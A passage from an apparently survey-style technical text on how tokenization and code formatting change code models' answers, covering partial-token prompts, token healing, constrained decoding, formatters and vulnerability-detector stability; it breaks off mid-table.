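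Yang and colleagues removed the direction associated with each word from the hidden states of its characters, replacing each state h with h − (h · w)w, where w is that direction scaled to length 1. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started the removal in the early layers, but hardly changed when they started it late. They also blocked attention between the characters of the same word. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered the recovery score in all three models, and blocking it from an early layer onwards lowered accuracy.

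Busigin and Pinter located the process more precisely with activation patching, which copies part of one run's internal state into another run. In one example, they split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". Both words end in the same piece, so the model can distinguish them at "or" only by using information from the piece before it. They copied the attention output at "or" in the second layer from the run with "poor" to the run with "error".

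Across more than 6,000 such pairs, this one change moved the later hidden state 53 percent of the way towards the copied word. Patching also raised the share of cases in which the most likely next token matched the one for the copied word, from 3.5 percent to 27.6 percent. When the patch came from an unrelated word, the share was only 3.9 percent.

When two words shared their first piece instead, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53 percent of the gap. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines that information with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in all 12 models they tested, though the process took more layers in some than in others.

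The rebuilding can also fail, depending on where the word is split. Llama 2 7B treated "ad" + "vanced" almost like the whole word "advanced" and predicted continuations such as "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Something similar could happen when a tokenizer splits `sortedLst` into "sorted", "L" and "st", because many English words begin with "st".

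None of these three studies tested code identifiers, so this last step is a guess. Busigin and Pinter's patching method works only on words that also exist as single tokens, which rules out most longer names in programs. The repetition test from Kaplan and colleagues could be used on `sortedLst` directly. More than a fifth of the ordinary words that the tokenizer splits failed this test at every layer, so some rare identifiers would probably fail it too. Word rebuilding also cannot explain the effect of edits to punctuation alone, such as changing `))` to `) )`, because there is no word to rebuild.

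### How the difference changes during training

Models have to learn to treat different segmentations of the same text alike. Jain and colleagues tracked this ability in OLMo-2 7B through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They considered each token in HumanEval prompts for a new segmentation with a probability of 50 percent, and compared the hidden state at the end of the resulting prompt with the one for the canonical segmentation.

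Let h⁰ be the canonical state at some layer and hᵘ the state for segmentation u. The displacement is:

xᵘ = hᵘ − h⁰

For S segmentations and vectors with D components, x̄ is the average displacement and x̄ᵢ is its component i. Jain and colleagues calculate two quantities:

mean displacement = ‖x̄‖, where x̄ = (1/S) × Σ xᵘ

variance = Σ (xᵘᵢ − x̄ᵢ)² / ((D − 1) × S), summed over all components and segmentations

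The mean measures how far retokenization moves the state in a common direction, and the variance measures how much the displacement varies between segmentations. Suppose two segmentations give displacements of (3, 1) and (1, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which has length 2, so the mean displacement is 2. The squared deviations add up to 4, and dividing by (2 − 1) × 2 gives a variance of 2.

Both quantities fell considerably during pretraining but did not reach zero. In the last layer, layer 32, the mean displacement grew instead. The mean displacement followed the same pattern for prompts with typos, so the model seems to become less sensitive to small disturbances in general, not only to new token boundaries.

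The growth in layer 32 needs careful interpretation. The layer 32 state comes from layer 31 through a single rescaling step, which divides each vector by its typical size and multiplies each component by a learned weight, without using information from other positions. The displacement formulas do not adjust for the length of the hidden states, so a change of scale during training could account for part of both trends. For example, if the displacement falls from 2 to 1 while the state's length falls from 10 to 4, the displacement halves in absolute terms but rises from 20 to 25 percent of the state's length.

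The model uses the last-layer state of the prompt's final token to choose the first token of its answer. That state therefore affects the output, unlike the last-layer states that Li and colleagues measured at earlier tokens in the prompt.

A separate test by Jain and colleagues measures how much information the model can extract from retokenized text, without relying on vector lengths. They gave OLMo-2 7B a retokenized Wikipedia passage followed by the same passage in canonical tokens. The average surprisal (the negative logarithm of each token's probability) on the canonical copy was about 0.06, compared with about 2.5 when the retokenized copy was left out. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of 94 percent and 8 percent per token. The gain from the retokenized copy increased over pretraining, which supports the view that training teaches the model to recognize the same text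 when it is split into different tokens. But the passages were in English, and copying text is much easier than repairing a program.

### Where the difference could do harm

In one sense, the claim that the problem starts in the embeddings is true by definition. The network receives only embeddings and their order, so any effect of an edit has to enter there. Replacing all the embeddings of the edited program with those of the original would restore the model's original answer, whatever caused the answer to change.

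The measurements also don't test whether tokens that cross grammar boundaries make the model's output worse. The tokenizer splits `. factorial` along grammar boundaries but not `.factorial`, and low similarity between their embeddings shows only that the embeddings differ. The embeddings of `sortedLst` and `sorted_lst` would differ even if each name were a single token. A first step would be to compare the similarity at each layer between programs whose answers flipped and those whose answers did not. Li and colleagues report similarity for each rule without separating these two groups.

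The `factorial` example would suit activation patching because the tokenizer produces two tokens with or without the space. In the faulty translation, the model named its factorial function `comb` and later called it `combin`. This mistake appeared in the answer, some distance from the edit in the prompt.

An experimenter could run the version without the space and, one layer at a time, copy in the hidden states of " factorial" and the dot before it from the run with the space. The states of any other edited tokens would have to stay unchanged. If the model wrote a consistent name when the states were copied at layer 5 but not at layer 30, the relevant information would have moved to the rest of the prompt somewhere between those layers. If copying did not produce a consistent name at any layer, the cause would lie in another part of the prompt.

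The test would also need a control, such as states copied from an unrelated edit. If those states corrected the name just as often, the flip would be due to general instability rather than the way the tokenizer split `.factorial`.

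## Code completion from a prompt that ends inside a token

When a code editor completes a line, the model's prompt ends wherever the programmer stopped typing. If it ends with `def main()`, a colon usually comes next, but many tokenizers encode `():` as a single token. With such a tokenizer, the token `()` is almost never followed by a separate colon in the training text. The model therefore learns to predict something else after `()`, such as the arrow in `def main() -> None:`.

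Xu and colleagues use this example to explain the partial token problem, in which ending a prompt partway through what would have been a single token distorts the model's predictions.

### The condition for a partial token

The tokenizer encodes the prompt before the model writes anything, so no token can cross the end of the prompt. If encode(s) stands for the canonical tokens of a string s, the problem can arise when:

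encode(prompt) + encode(continuation) ≠ encode(prompt + continuation)

If the prompt `def main()` and the continuation `:` are tokenized separately, the sequence ends in the two tokens "()" and ":", but if they are tokenized together, it ends in the single token "():". Developers train models only on the second kind of sequence.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's probabilities can contradict each other when a prompt ends inside a token. After "Hello", the small model OLMo2-1B gives the token " world" a probability of about 3 percent, but after "Hello wor", it gives "ld" only about 0.05 percent. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because any text that continues "Hello" with " world" must first continue it with " wor".

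English prose mostly avoids the problem because tokens usually include the space before a word, so a prompt that ends with a complete word also ends at a token boundary. The problem returns if the prompt ends with a space. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.98 to " one" after "In the kingdom of the blind, the". If the prompt already includes the space, the probability of "one" is 0.0000005.

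Chat applications rarely have this problem either, because a special marker separates the user's message from the reply.

### How often punctuation ends inside a token

Xu and colleagues measured how often a prompt that stops after a punctuation mark would stop inside a token. They took 200 pieces of code in each of six programming languages and calculated:

misalignment rate = (punctuation marks with no token boundary directly after them) / (all punctuation marks)

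If `():` is one token, for example, two of its three marks count as misaligned. The table gives the rates in percent.

| Tokenizer | Python | Java | JavaScript | Go | PHP | Ruby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, Llama 3, OLMo 2 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 55.8 | 52.5 | 62.4 |
| Hunyuan | 66.3 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 53.2 | 51.3 | 59.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 65.7 | 62.1 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 51.0 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 57.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 |
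| Gemma | 25.1 | 24.9 | 23.8 | 16.2 | 32.8 | 17.0 |

The rates are high because most pretokenization rules let neighbouring punctuation marks merge. Gemma's tokenizer evidently merges them less often.

These figures do not measure the share of completions that go wrong in practice, because they give equal weight to every punctuation mark as a place where a prompt might end. They also exclude prompts that end in the middle of a name, which are common in code editors.

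### Copying code from the prompt

To measure the effect on predictions, Xu and colleagues asked models to copy code, a task with an obvious answer. They used 300 programs from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Each prompt contained the full program, an instruction to repeat it, and the beginning of the repetition, which stopped at a punctuation mark inside a token. For comparison, they also cut each prompt back to the start of that token.

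| Model | Test cases | Correct, prompt ends inside a token | Correct, prompt cut back | Fall in probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5,223 | 5.1% | 88.5% | about 1,900-fold |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5,863 | 5.2% | 99.2% | about 900-fold |
| OLMo-2 7B | 5,863 | 6.7% | 99.3% | about 900-fold |
| Mistral Nemo | 4,729 | 5.0% | 99.8% | about 1,000-fold |
| Gemma-3 4B | 2,325 | 4.0% | 99.6% | about 10-fold |

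The last column converts the published average differences in log-probability into ratios, assuming natural logarithms.

Accuracy on code fell by 83 to 96 percentage points. In similar tests with Chinese and German sentences, it fell by 61 to 79 points. Gemma's tokenizer produced fewer test cases, but Gemma did no better on them than the other models. Its probabilities fell much less, but under greedy decoding even a tenfold fall can let another token rank first.

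In one test, the prompt contained the full line `def reverse_words(s)` and then repeated part of it. When the repetition stopped after the opening bracket, Qwen3-32B wrote `)` and left out the parameter. When it stopped before the bracket, the model correctly wrote `(s)`.

Models also tended to insert an extra space, for example writing " append" where the original had ".append". This is easy to explain if the prompt already ended in the dot. The tokenizer would turn "." and "append" into a single token, but it can produce "." followed by " append", so the model writes `. append`. Li and colleagues added the same unusual spacing to programs by hand.

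Xu and colleagues also tested the models on a more realistic task, with prompts that contained a description of a function and part of its code. The models produced the expected characters in 2 to 6 percent of cases when the prompt ended inside a token, and in 36 to 76 percent when it was shorter and ended at a token boundary. Other continuations could have been valid, so these figures probably understate how often the models were right.

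Larger models did no better, and many did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model learns its tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly, so it assigns a lower probability to a colon after `()`. They did not test this explanation. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that the largest model in each family was less sensitive to extra spaces than the medium one.

### Backing up before the model continues

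The simplest remedy is token healing, which Lundberg and Ribeiro described in 2023. It removes the last token of the prompt and requires the model's next token to begin with the removed text. For `def main()`, it removes "()" and allows any token that begins with those characters, including "():". The model then continues as usual.

In the copying test, token healing raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on code from 5.1 to 94.1 percent. Llama, OLMo and Mistral all scored above 99 percent. Token healing worked less well in German, where accuracy was between 83 and 91 percent.

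Removing one token is not always enough. Vieira and colleagues give the example of "Hello, worl", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes only the "l". The most probable token that begins with "l" is "l", so the model generates it again and continues to "Hello, worlwide".

Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion*, remove the last three tokens of the prompt instead. The model must then reproduce the removed text, but it can use different token boundaries. At each step, the software allows only tokens that match the removed text still to be reproduced, whether they cover part of it or extend beyond it. The restriction ends once the model has reproduced all the removed text.

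They tested whether the finished programs worked, which the copying test did not measure. They cut off correct solutions to programming problems at various places and had two 2023 models, StarCoder and LLaMA 7B, complete them. The table gives the percentage of StarCoder's Python programs that passed their tests. In the last column, the prompt ended at the last complete word and the model ran without token alignment.

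| Where the prompt ended | No remedy | Token alignment | Prompt cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a word | 30 | 57 | 53 |
| Inside a run of punctuation | 45 | 59 | 58 |
| After the indentation of a line | 17 | 43 | 49 |
| After a space between words | 54 | 56 | 57 |
| Inside a run of spaces or line breaks | 32 | 44 | 49 |

In one example, the prompt stopped partway through a function, after the letters `re`. Without token alignment, the model treated them as a variable name and wrote `re = []`. With alignment, it wrote `return` and finished the function in one line.

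Indentation is a problem because tokenizers often encode several spaces as one token. If a new line needs eight spaces and the prompt already contains four, the model must add four more, although in training it usually saw all eight as one token. In Java and JavaScript, which do not use indentation to mark blocks, cuts within whitespace mattered much less. Cuts within punctuation still mattered, and token alignment raised StarCoder's JavaScript score for these cuts from 24 to 46 percent.

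The problem can also distort ordinary benchmark scores. StarCoder's tokenizer often joins a line break to the spaces after it, so a prompt that ends with a line break may end inside a token. On the standard JavaScript version of the benchmark, token alignment raised StarCoder's score from 27.2 to 44.0 percent.

Token alignment added an average of 3 to 7 milliseconds, plus the time to regenerate the removed tokens. Removing one token instead of three saved a little time but lowered the results by an average of 3.7 percent. When the prompt did not end inside a token, token alignment usually changed the score by less than three points, so an editor can use it without first checking how the prompt ends.

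### Adding up all the ways to cover the prompt

Exact methods consider every token sequence that could have produced the prompt's text. A sequence covers a prompt if its text begins with the prompt and only its last token extends past the end, if any does. Adding up the probabilities of these sequences gives the probability that a text begins with the prompt:

P(text begins with x) = Σ P(t), summed over all token sequences t that cover x

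The probability of a continuation is then:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(text begins with prompt + continuation) / P(text begins with prompt)

Suppose a prompt ends with `def main()`, and that after `def main` a model gives the token "()" a probability of 0.05, "():" 0.15, and "():" with a line break 0.75. All three tokens fit the prompt, and their probabilities total 0.95. The last two include a colon, so the probability that a colon comes next is at least 0.90/0.95, or about 95 percent. Ordinary decoding starts from "()" and ignores the other two tokens.

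This calculation assigns about 98 percent of the probability for "Hello, worl" to the sequence with the token " world". Token healing could not produce that sequence because it never removed " wor".

The number of covering sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. Hayase and colleagues calculated that for prompts averaging 23.5 tokens, a model would have to process about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens to check every covering sequence. Vieira and colleagues therefore also offer an approximation that keeps only the most probable sequences.

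A faster approach is to consider only canonical sequences. Once the start of the last token is fixed, the text before it has just one canonical segmentation, so the software only has to try the possible starting points. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*.

ByteSampler, a program by Hayase and colleagues, reduces the work further. With BPE, a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical, so ByteSampler can discard a sequence as soon as one pair fails. In their comparison, it processed an average of 0.72 more tokens than ordinary decoding, while the method of Phan and colleagues processed 2.09 more when it reused earlier results and 49.47 more when it did not. Both methods are exact only if we ignore the usually small probability that a model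 assigns to sequences its tokenizer would never produce.

In the copying test, ByteSampler scored 100 percent on code with all four models that Xu and colleagues tried. The models could therefore copy the code, and the forced boundary had caused the failures. ByteSampler averaged at most 1.12 extra runs of the network per completion.

Exact methods had a smaller advantage over the simpler remedies on harder tasks. Phan and colleagues removed random stretches of code from HumanEval solutions and had Code Llama 7B fill the gaps. When the prompt ended with the code before the gap, 45.0 percent of the programs passed their tests. Token healing raised this to 62.7 percent, token alignment to 63.0 and the exact method to 63.9.

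A different prompt layout worked just as well without any correction. When the prompt gave the code before the gap, then the code after it, then a marker, 64.9 percent of the programs passed. The marker separates the unfinished token from the new text, so the model does not have to complete that token directly. This layout works only with models trained on it.

There is little reason to use exact decoding for the whole answer. On complete HumanEval problems, Code Llama 7B solved 32.3 percent with ordinary tokens and 28.7 percent when it generated one byte at a time. On MBPP, it solved 40.6 percent with ordinary tokens and 42.4 percent with bytes. Generating each byte separately also takes more computation. ByteSampler can instead correct the end of the prompt once, after which the model continues with ordinary tokens.

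### Unfinished prompts and reformatted programs

The partial token problem differs from the formatting sensitivity that Li and colleagues measured. Their programs were complete, so the models always received canonical tokens. A prompt that ends inside a token leaves the text unchanged but forces a boundary where the tokenizer would not have placed one.

Token healing and token alignment change only the last few tokens of a prompt, so they would not affect how the tokenizer splits `.factorial` in the middle of a program. ByteSampler would not change that split either, because it keeps the canonical tokens there.

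Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models can cope fairly well with unusual segmentations in a prompt. But when a prompt ends inside a token, the model must itself write an unusual token sequence, which it learned to avoid in training.

Formatting can still affect where partial tokens occur. For example, if a programmer writes `def main() :`, with a space before the colon, a prompt that stops after the brackets can end at a token boundary.

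### Token boundaries when a grammar restricts the output

A similar problem arises in constrained decoding, where software blocks any next token that would make the model's output invalid under a grammar. One subword token can cover two of the grammar's units. *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (2026) gives an example in which a single token contains both the keyword `module` and the space after it.

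A model can also generate a grammar token in pieces. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writing the operator `bvand` begins with "b" and "v". Those letters could also begin `bvor` or `bvlshr`, so the parser cannot move on yet.

If the software allowed only subword tokens that fit inside one grammar token, it would block "():" and force the model to write the same characters as smaller tokens. The result would again be a sequence the model had rarely seen in training. Hayase and colleagues list constrained generation among the situations where the partial token problem occurs.

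In *Weave of Formal Thought*, Bouayad (2026) calls the mismatch between subword tokens and grammar tokens the main algorithmic obstacle to constrained decoding for real programming languages. A lexer takes the longest possible grammar token, so it needs the next character to determine whether a minus sign in Java is complete or the start of `--` or `-=`.

Bouayad's software keeps track of all such possibilities. It checks each subword token that the model might write next and allows it if at least one possibility remains valid. A subword token can therefore end inside a grammar token or contain several. Bouayad states that, under standard assumptions about the grammar, the software allows every subword token that could lead to a valid program and blocks all others. The reported experiments test a separate training method, so they do not show whether the software improves the programs a model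 writes.

Even when the grammar allows only one text, the model may be able to write it with different tokens. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* describes such a case with Qwen3.5-0.8B. After an opening bracket and a line break, the model gave a single space only about 1.3 times the probability of the canonical token of three spaces. Greedy decoding chose the single space, and the model continued in short tokens, even splitting "house" into "h", "ous" and "e". The output took about 40 percent more tokens. Software with slightly different rounding chose the canonical token instead.

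The method in *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) inserts the canonical tokens wherever the grammar fixes the text. This saves tokens, but it can change the values the model fills in afterwards, because those values depend on the tokens before them.

A grammar can also forbid formatting that a model would normally use. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) had models write TOML configuration files, where the space before an equals sign is optional. With a grammar that covered all of TOML, 62.5 percent of the files from Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B exactly matched the reference. When the grammar forbade the space before the equals sign, only 1.9 percent did, mostly because the model ran out of time or tokens before it finished. Forbidding comments made no difference.

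The same rule lowered Gemma-2 2B's score from 48.1 to 28.6 percent but Qwen-2.5 32B's only from 41.3 to 39.7 percent. Because the rule blocks any token that combines the space with the equals sign, tokenization may have contributed to the losses. Biagiola and colleagues did not test this.

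## Standardising or removing formatting before the model reads the code

Token healing and similar methods correct only the end of a prompt. Users can control the formatting of the rest by changing the code before the model reads it, usually with an automatic formatter, which rewrites optional spaces and line breaks according to fixed rules.

Suppose x and y are two versions of a program that differ only in optional spacing. A formatter F turns both into the same text, so the tokenizer returns the same tokens for both:

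F(x) = F(y), so encode(F(x)) = encode(F(y))

With greedy decoding, the model then gives the same answer to both versions, apart from rounding errors. This works only if the formatter sets every optional space and line break itself. Some formatters keep part of the programmer's layout, so their output can still differ.

### What a formatter can fix

A formatter makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. In the translation example from Li and colleagues, the model gave the correct answer only when the code had a space after the dot in `. factorial`. A formatter that follows most style guides would remove that space, so the model would get this task wrong every time.

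The average gain would also be small, since the extra spaces turned a net 0.8 percent of the nine models' answers from correct to incorrect. Some models, such as Llama-3 8B in Java, would benefit more.

A formatter applies the same style to every program, so a poor choice affects them all. Testing a style on the model is safer than relying on how common it is in training data, because an edited form's rarity on GitHub did not predict how much it lowered accuracy.

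Formatters also leave names unchanged. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) tested renaming on three models that repair security flaws. In only 10 cases, all of which models had repaired correctly, local variables were given other natural names, such as `size` instead of `len`. The models then failed to produce an equivalent repair in 40 to 70 percent of cases. In one case, changing `plenbytes` to `nbytes` made a model insert an irrelevant function call instead of the missing safety check. Because the test started from correct repairs, it could detect renaming making repairs worse but not better. One person judged the results by hand.

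### Removing the formatting altogether

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, went further and removed as much formatting as the language allows. They wanted to save money, since companies charge for model use by the token. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, to fill in a missing middle section of code. Each prompt also described the problem, and they ran tests to check the completed program.

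The software removed indentation, line breaks and spaces from Java, C++ and C# code wherever the program would still work without them. In Python code, it removed only spaces within lines. The formatted versions followed Google's style guides or PEP 8, Python's standard style guide, so the study compares code in a common style with code that has almost no formatting. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the published results.

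| Language | Tasks | Correct, formatted | Correct, unformatted | Input code tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 314 | 54.6% | 55.0% | 31.1% |
| C# | 318 | 64.4% | 64.4% | 25.3% |
| Java | 355 | 55.6% | 57.5% | 34.9% |
| Python | 330 | 61.2% | 61.6% | 6.5% |

Accuracy rose in 20 of the 40 combinations of model and language, fell in 15 and stayed the same in five. The largest fall was 4.2 points, for the small model Phi-3.5 in C++. Only four changes were statistically significant, all of them gains, including GPT-4o's rise from 66.4 to 71.5 percent in Python.

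The savings would probably be smaller in ordinary projects. Pan and colleagues also ran GPT-4o's tokenizer on 100,000 source files in each of Java, C# and C++. Removing the formatting saved 14.7 percent of the tokens in the Java files, compared with 33.9 percent in the Java benchmark. The benchmark figures also leave out the problem description, which takes up part of every prompt.

Removing only one kind of formatting was riskier for one of the three models that Pan and colleagues tested this way. The table shows Gemini 1.5's accuracy in percent.

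| Removed | C++ | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.5 | 77.4 | 67.9 |
| Spaces within lines | 64.6 | 71.3 | 63.7 |
| Indentation | 66.6 | 71.1 | 65.1 |
| Line breaks | 66.9 | 73.9 | 62.8 |
| All three | 67.2 | 76.4 | 67.9 |

Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o showed no significant differences between partly and fully unformatted code. Pan and colleagues suggest that half-formatted code is less common in training data than either extreme, but they did not count how often it occurs.

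The models mostly wrote formatted code even when the input had no formatting. A detailed instruction to omit formatting shortened GPT-4o's output by 26 to 36 percent in Java, C++ and C# without lowering its accuracy. The same instruction reduced Gemini 1.5's accuracy in C++ from 67.2 to 11.1 percent. Gemini also deleted necessary spaces, writing `staticbool` for `static bool`, for example.

A tool can avoid this risk by removing formatting from the model's input and restoring it in the output. Pan and colleagues built such a tool on two existing formatters, Uncrustify and YAPF. It took an average of 76 milliseconds per program and preserved the syntax tree of every benchmark program. Code editors often send unfinished code, which a formatter may be unable to parse, so the tool separates the last unfinished block and temporarily adds any missing brackets to the rest.

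### Flips behind an unchanged average

These results don't contradict the flip rates that Li and colleagues found, because gains and losses can cancel out. Gemini 1.5's score on the Java tasks was 67.9 percent (241 of 355) both with and without formatting. The score would be the same if no answers flipped or if 15 flipped in each direction, which is about the average rate for the spacing rules.

Pan and colleagues must have counted flips to test for significance, but they publish only accuracies and significance levels. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that go from right to wrong, b, with the number that go from wrong to right, c:

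χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A change is significant at the 5 percent level if χ² is above about 3.84. For GPT-4o in Python, correct answers rose from 219 to 236, so c − b is 17 and at least 17 tasks flipped. The change was significant, so 17² / (b + c) must exceed 3.84, which means at most about 75 tasks flipped. The flip rate was therefore between 5 and 23 percent of the 330 tasks. The spacing sensitivities of all nine models in the other study fall within that range.

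Removing formatting is also a much larger edit than adding one kind of space, so it could have caused more flips. But the problem descriptions may have made the models less dependent on the code, whereas in Li and colleagues' translation tasks, the program was the only description of what to write.

The results support removing formatting to save tokens, at least for code completion with these models, but they are much weaker evidence that removing it will leave a particular answer unchanged.

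### Whitespace in instructions for coding agents

Coding agents also read instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, which tell them how to work on a project. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes software that standardises the whitespace in these files. It converts line endings to one kind, removes spaces at the ends of lines, replaces leading tabs with spaces and collapses repeated blank lines. This is meant to give an agent the same tokens whether someone edited the file on Windows or Linux.

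The software skips code blocks and the settings at the top of each file, so it does not standardise the source code that an agent reads. Li and colleagues made their edits in that source code.

Madatha's system also measures how far the wording of an instruction file has drifted from an approved version. It compares the sets of words A and B in the two versions:

J(A, B) = (words in both versions) / (words in either version)

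The system rates the risk as low when J is at least 0.80 and high when it is below 0.60. Adding one new word to a file with 100 different words gives a J of 100/101, or about 0.99. If that word is "not", the change can reverse an instruction and still be rated low risk.

Madatha calls the combination of whitespace clean-up and drift measure "a detection mechanism, not a validated behavioural predictor", and proposes testing whether drift scores predict changes in agents' success rates. That experiment would not test the whitespace clean-up, because J ignores whitespace. Madatha reports no comparison of agents with and without the clean-up, so its benefit remains a reasonable guess.

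### Security verdicts under harmless edits

Unstable answers are a particular problem in security review, where a model decides whether code contains a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit). *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) points out that attackers can rewrite vulnerable code to avoid detection. A formatter would undo changes in spacing, but it would not reverse renaming or remove added code that never runs.

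In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) measured how often such edits change a model's prediction. They tested 16 kinds of edit on 2,732 C and C++ functions from Devign, a dataset of real code in which each function is labelled vulnerable or not. The models were VulBERTa and PLBART, which other researchers had trained to detect vulnerable code. On average, 6.3 kinds of edit could be applied to each function. Four kinds could be applied to every function, and these changed whitespace, comments or code that never runs.

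The verdict changed in 49 percent of cases, from vulnerable to not vulnerable in 25 percent and the other way in 24 percent. Choosing the second verdict by coin toss would also produce a change about half the time.

This rate covers all 16 edits, so it does not measure the effect of whitespace alone. The detectors were also weak to begin with. VulBERTa was about 65 percent accurate and PLBART about 63 percent, while labelling every function safe would be about 54 percent accurate on the full dataset. A stronger model would probably have fewer borderline cases.

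Hort and colleagues also tested 39 kinds of edit that are supposed to preserve a function's behaviour, taken from the published software of four earlier studies. They checked up to 20 edited functions for each kind, and for 23 kinds they found at least one function whose behaviour had changed. If an edit changes the behaviour, a changed verdict may be correct, so a tester who assumes the software preserves behaviour can overestimate the flip rate.

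Larger studies mostly report average performance. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), several studies found that models performed worse after code was renamed, reordered or reformatted. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* tested four rewrites of conditions and loops, and most models did worse, by varying amounts. The performance of UniXcoder, a small code model, fell by only 0.1 percent on average.

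A detector's verdict can also stay the same while its explanation changes. *Beyond True or False* (2026) therefore checks the explanations as well, using 100 edited programs in which the lines that cause the flaw are unchanged.

### Measuring flips in an evaluation

A tester has to separate changes in a model's answer caused by an edit from ordinary variation between runs. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results in three runs with the same prompt and code, although Gemini came close.

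*Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) measured this variation by asking models three times to name the type of security flaw in unchanged Python code. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B gave the same answer all three times for 81.87 percent of the programs in one dataset, while DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B did so for only 8.26 percent of those in another. These answers can vary more than a pass or fail because there are many types of flaw to choose from.

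Repeated runs on the original code provide a baseline. For example, if 8 percent of verdicts differ between two runs on the unedited code and 12 percent differ after an edit, the edit adds roughly four percentage points.

Accuracy alone may not identify the most stable model. *SoK* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, compared six large language models and a trained version of UniXcoder on vulnerability detection. Accuracy on the original code correlated only weakly with robustness to deliberately misleading edits. A comparison of seven models is weak evidence about models in general, but the result is a good reason to measure both accuracy and robustness.

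A useful test report would give the accuracy for each version of the code, the number of flips in each direction, and the flip rate between repeated runs. Reporting each version separately also reveals losses under a single style that an average could hide.

### Voting over equivalent versions

A user can run a model on several equivalent versions of a program and take the most common verdict. If three verdicts are independent and each is correct with probability p, the majority is correct with probability:

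p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At 65 percent accuracy per verdict, this gives about 72 percent. But verdicts on versions of the same program are not independent, because a model that misunderstands one version may misunderstand the others too. If the model is wrong on most versions of a program, voting makes the wrong answer more likely. Voting can therefore make verdicts more stable without raising overall accuracy.

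Hort and colleagues tried majority voting, averaging the predicted probabilities, and weighting the edits differently. They also combined the two models. No method was more accurate than VulBERTa on the original code. Both detectors were weak, so voting might work better with stronger models.

In security review, missing a flaw may do more harm than a false alarm. A cautious reviewer could examine every program that the model flags in at least one version, but this would produce more false alarms. If a model has a 10 percent chance of flagging each version of a safe program, independently of the others, it has about a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of flagging at least one of five versions.

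Li and colleagues suggest combining predictions from several tokenizations of the same input, which retokenization could supply, but they did not test this.

### Choosing an answer with tests

When a model writes code, tests can pick out a working program even if most attempts fail, so a formatting change that turns a wrong answer into a right one is useful. In the study by Li and colleagues, trying one version with extra spaces as well as the original would have solved an additional 3.7 percent of cases on average.

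The gain depends on the quality of the tests, because a wrong program can pass weak tests. If evaluators use a benchmark's own tests to choose the best of five answers, they can't fairly compare the score with that of a model that had one attempt.

Without ready-made tests, users can compare the model's answers with each other. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One rewords the request, collects several programs and checks whether they return the same results on random inputs. The other, CCTEST, gives a code completion system several equivalent versions of a program and selects the completion closest to the average. Both can miss an error that all or most of the answers share.

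## Tokenizers and training methods that could reduce the effect

A formatter makes spacing uniform before the model reads the code, but someone has to run it, and it doesn't change names. Model developers could instead change how the tokenizer splits code or how they train the model on the resulting tokens. Researchers have proposed tokens that follow the grammar, tokens that stay the same when a word's spelling varies, training on random splits, and models that read single bytes.

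The studies in this section measured how well tokens fit the grammar, how accurate models are on ordinary code, or how well models cope with altered prose. None used Li and colleagues' method of comparing a model's answers on equivalent versions of a program, so their results can suggest which proposals are promising, but not how many flips each would prevent.

Methods that only stop names from being split differently could probably prevent only a minority of the flips, since Li and colleagues' results link at most about a quarter of them to changes in how names are split.

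### Tokens that stay within grammar boundaries

Chirkova and Troshin (2023), in *CodeBPE*, tested how far tokens should be allowed to cross the boundaries between grammar tokens. They trained the 140-million-parameter model PLBART from scratch with several tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The tokenizers differed in what they could merge:

- Level 0 keeps every punctuation mark except the underscore separate, so no subword token can contain parts of two grammar tokens.
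- Level 1 also allows runs of punctuation, such as `]):`.
- Level 2 also lets a dot join a word, as in `.shape`.
- Level 3 allows simple code patterns, such as `for i in range`.
- Level 4 allows any combination.

Many code models of the time used tokenization similar to Level 0. The tokenizers that Li and colleagues studied can produce both `():` and `.factor` as single tokens, so they are closer to Level 2.

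The table shows how much each level shortened Python code and what percentage of translated programs passed their tests.

| Level | Length compared with Level 0 | Passed, Python | Passed, Java |
|---|---|---|---|
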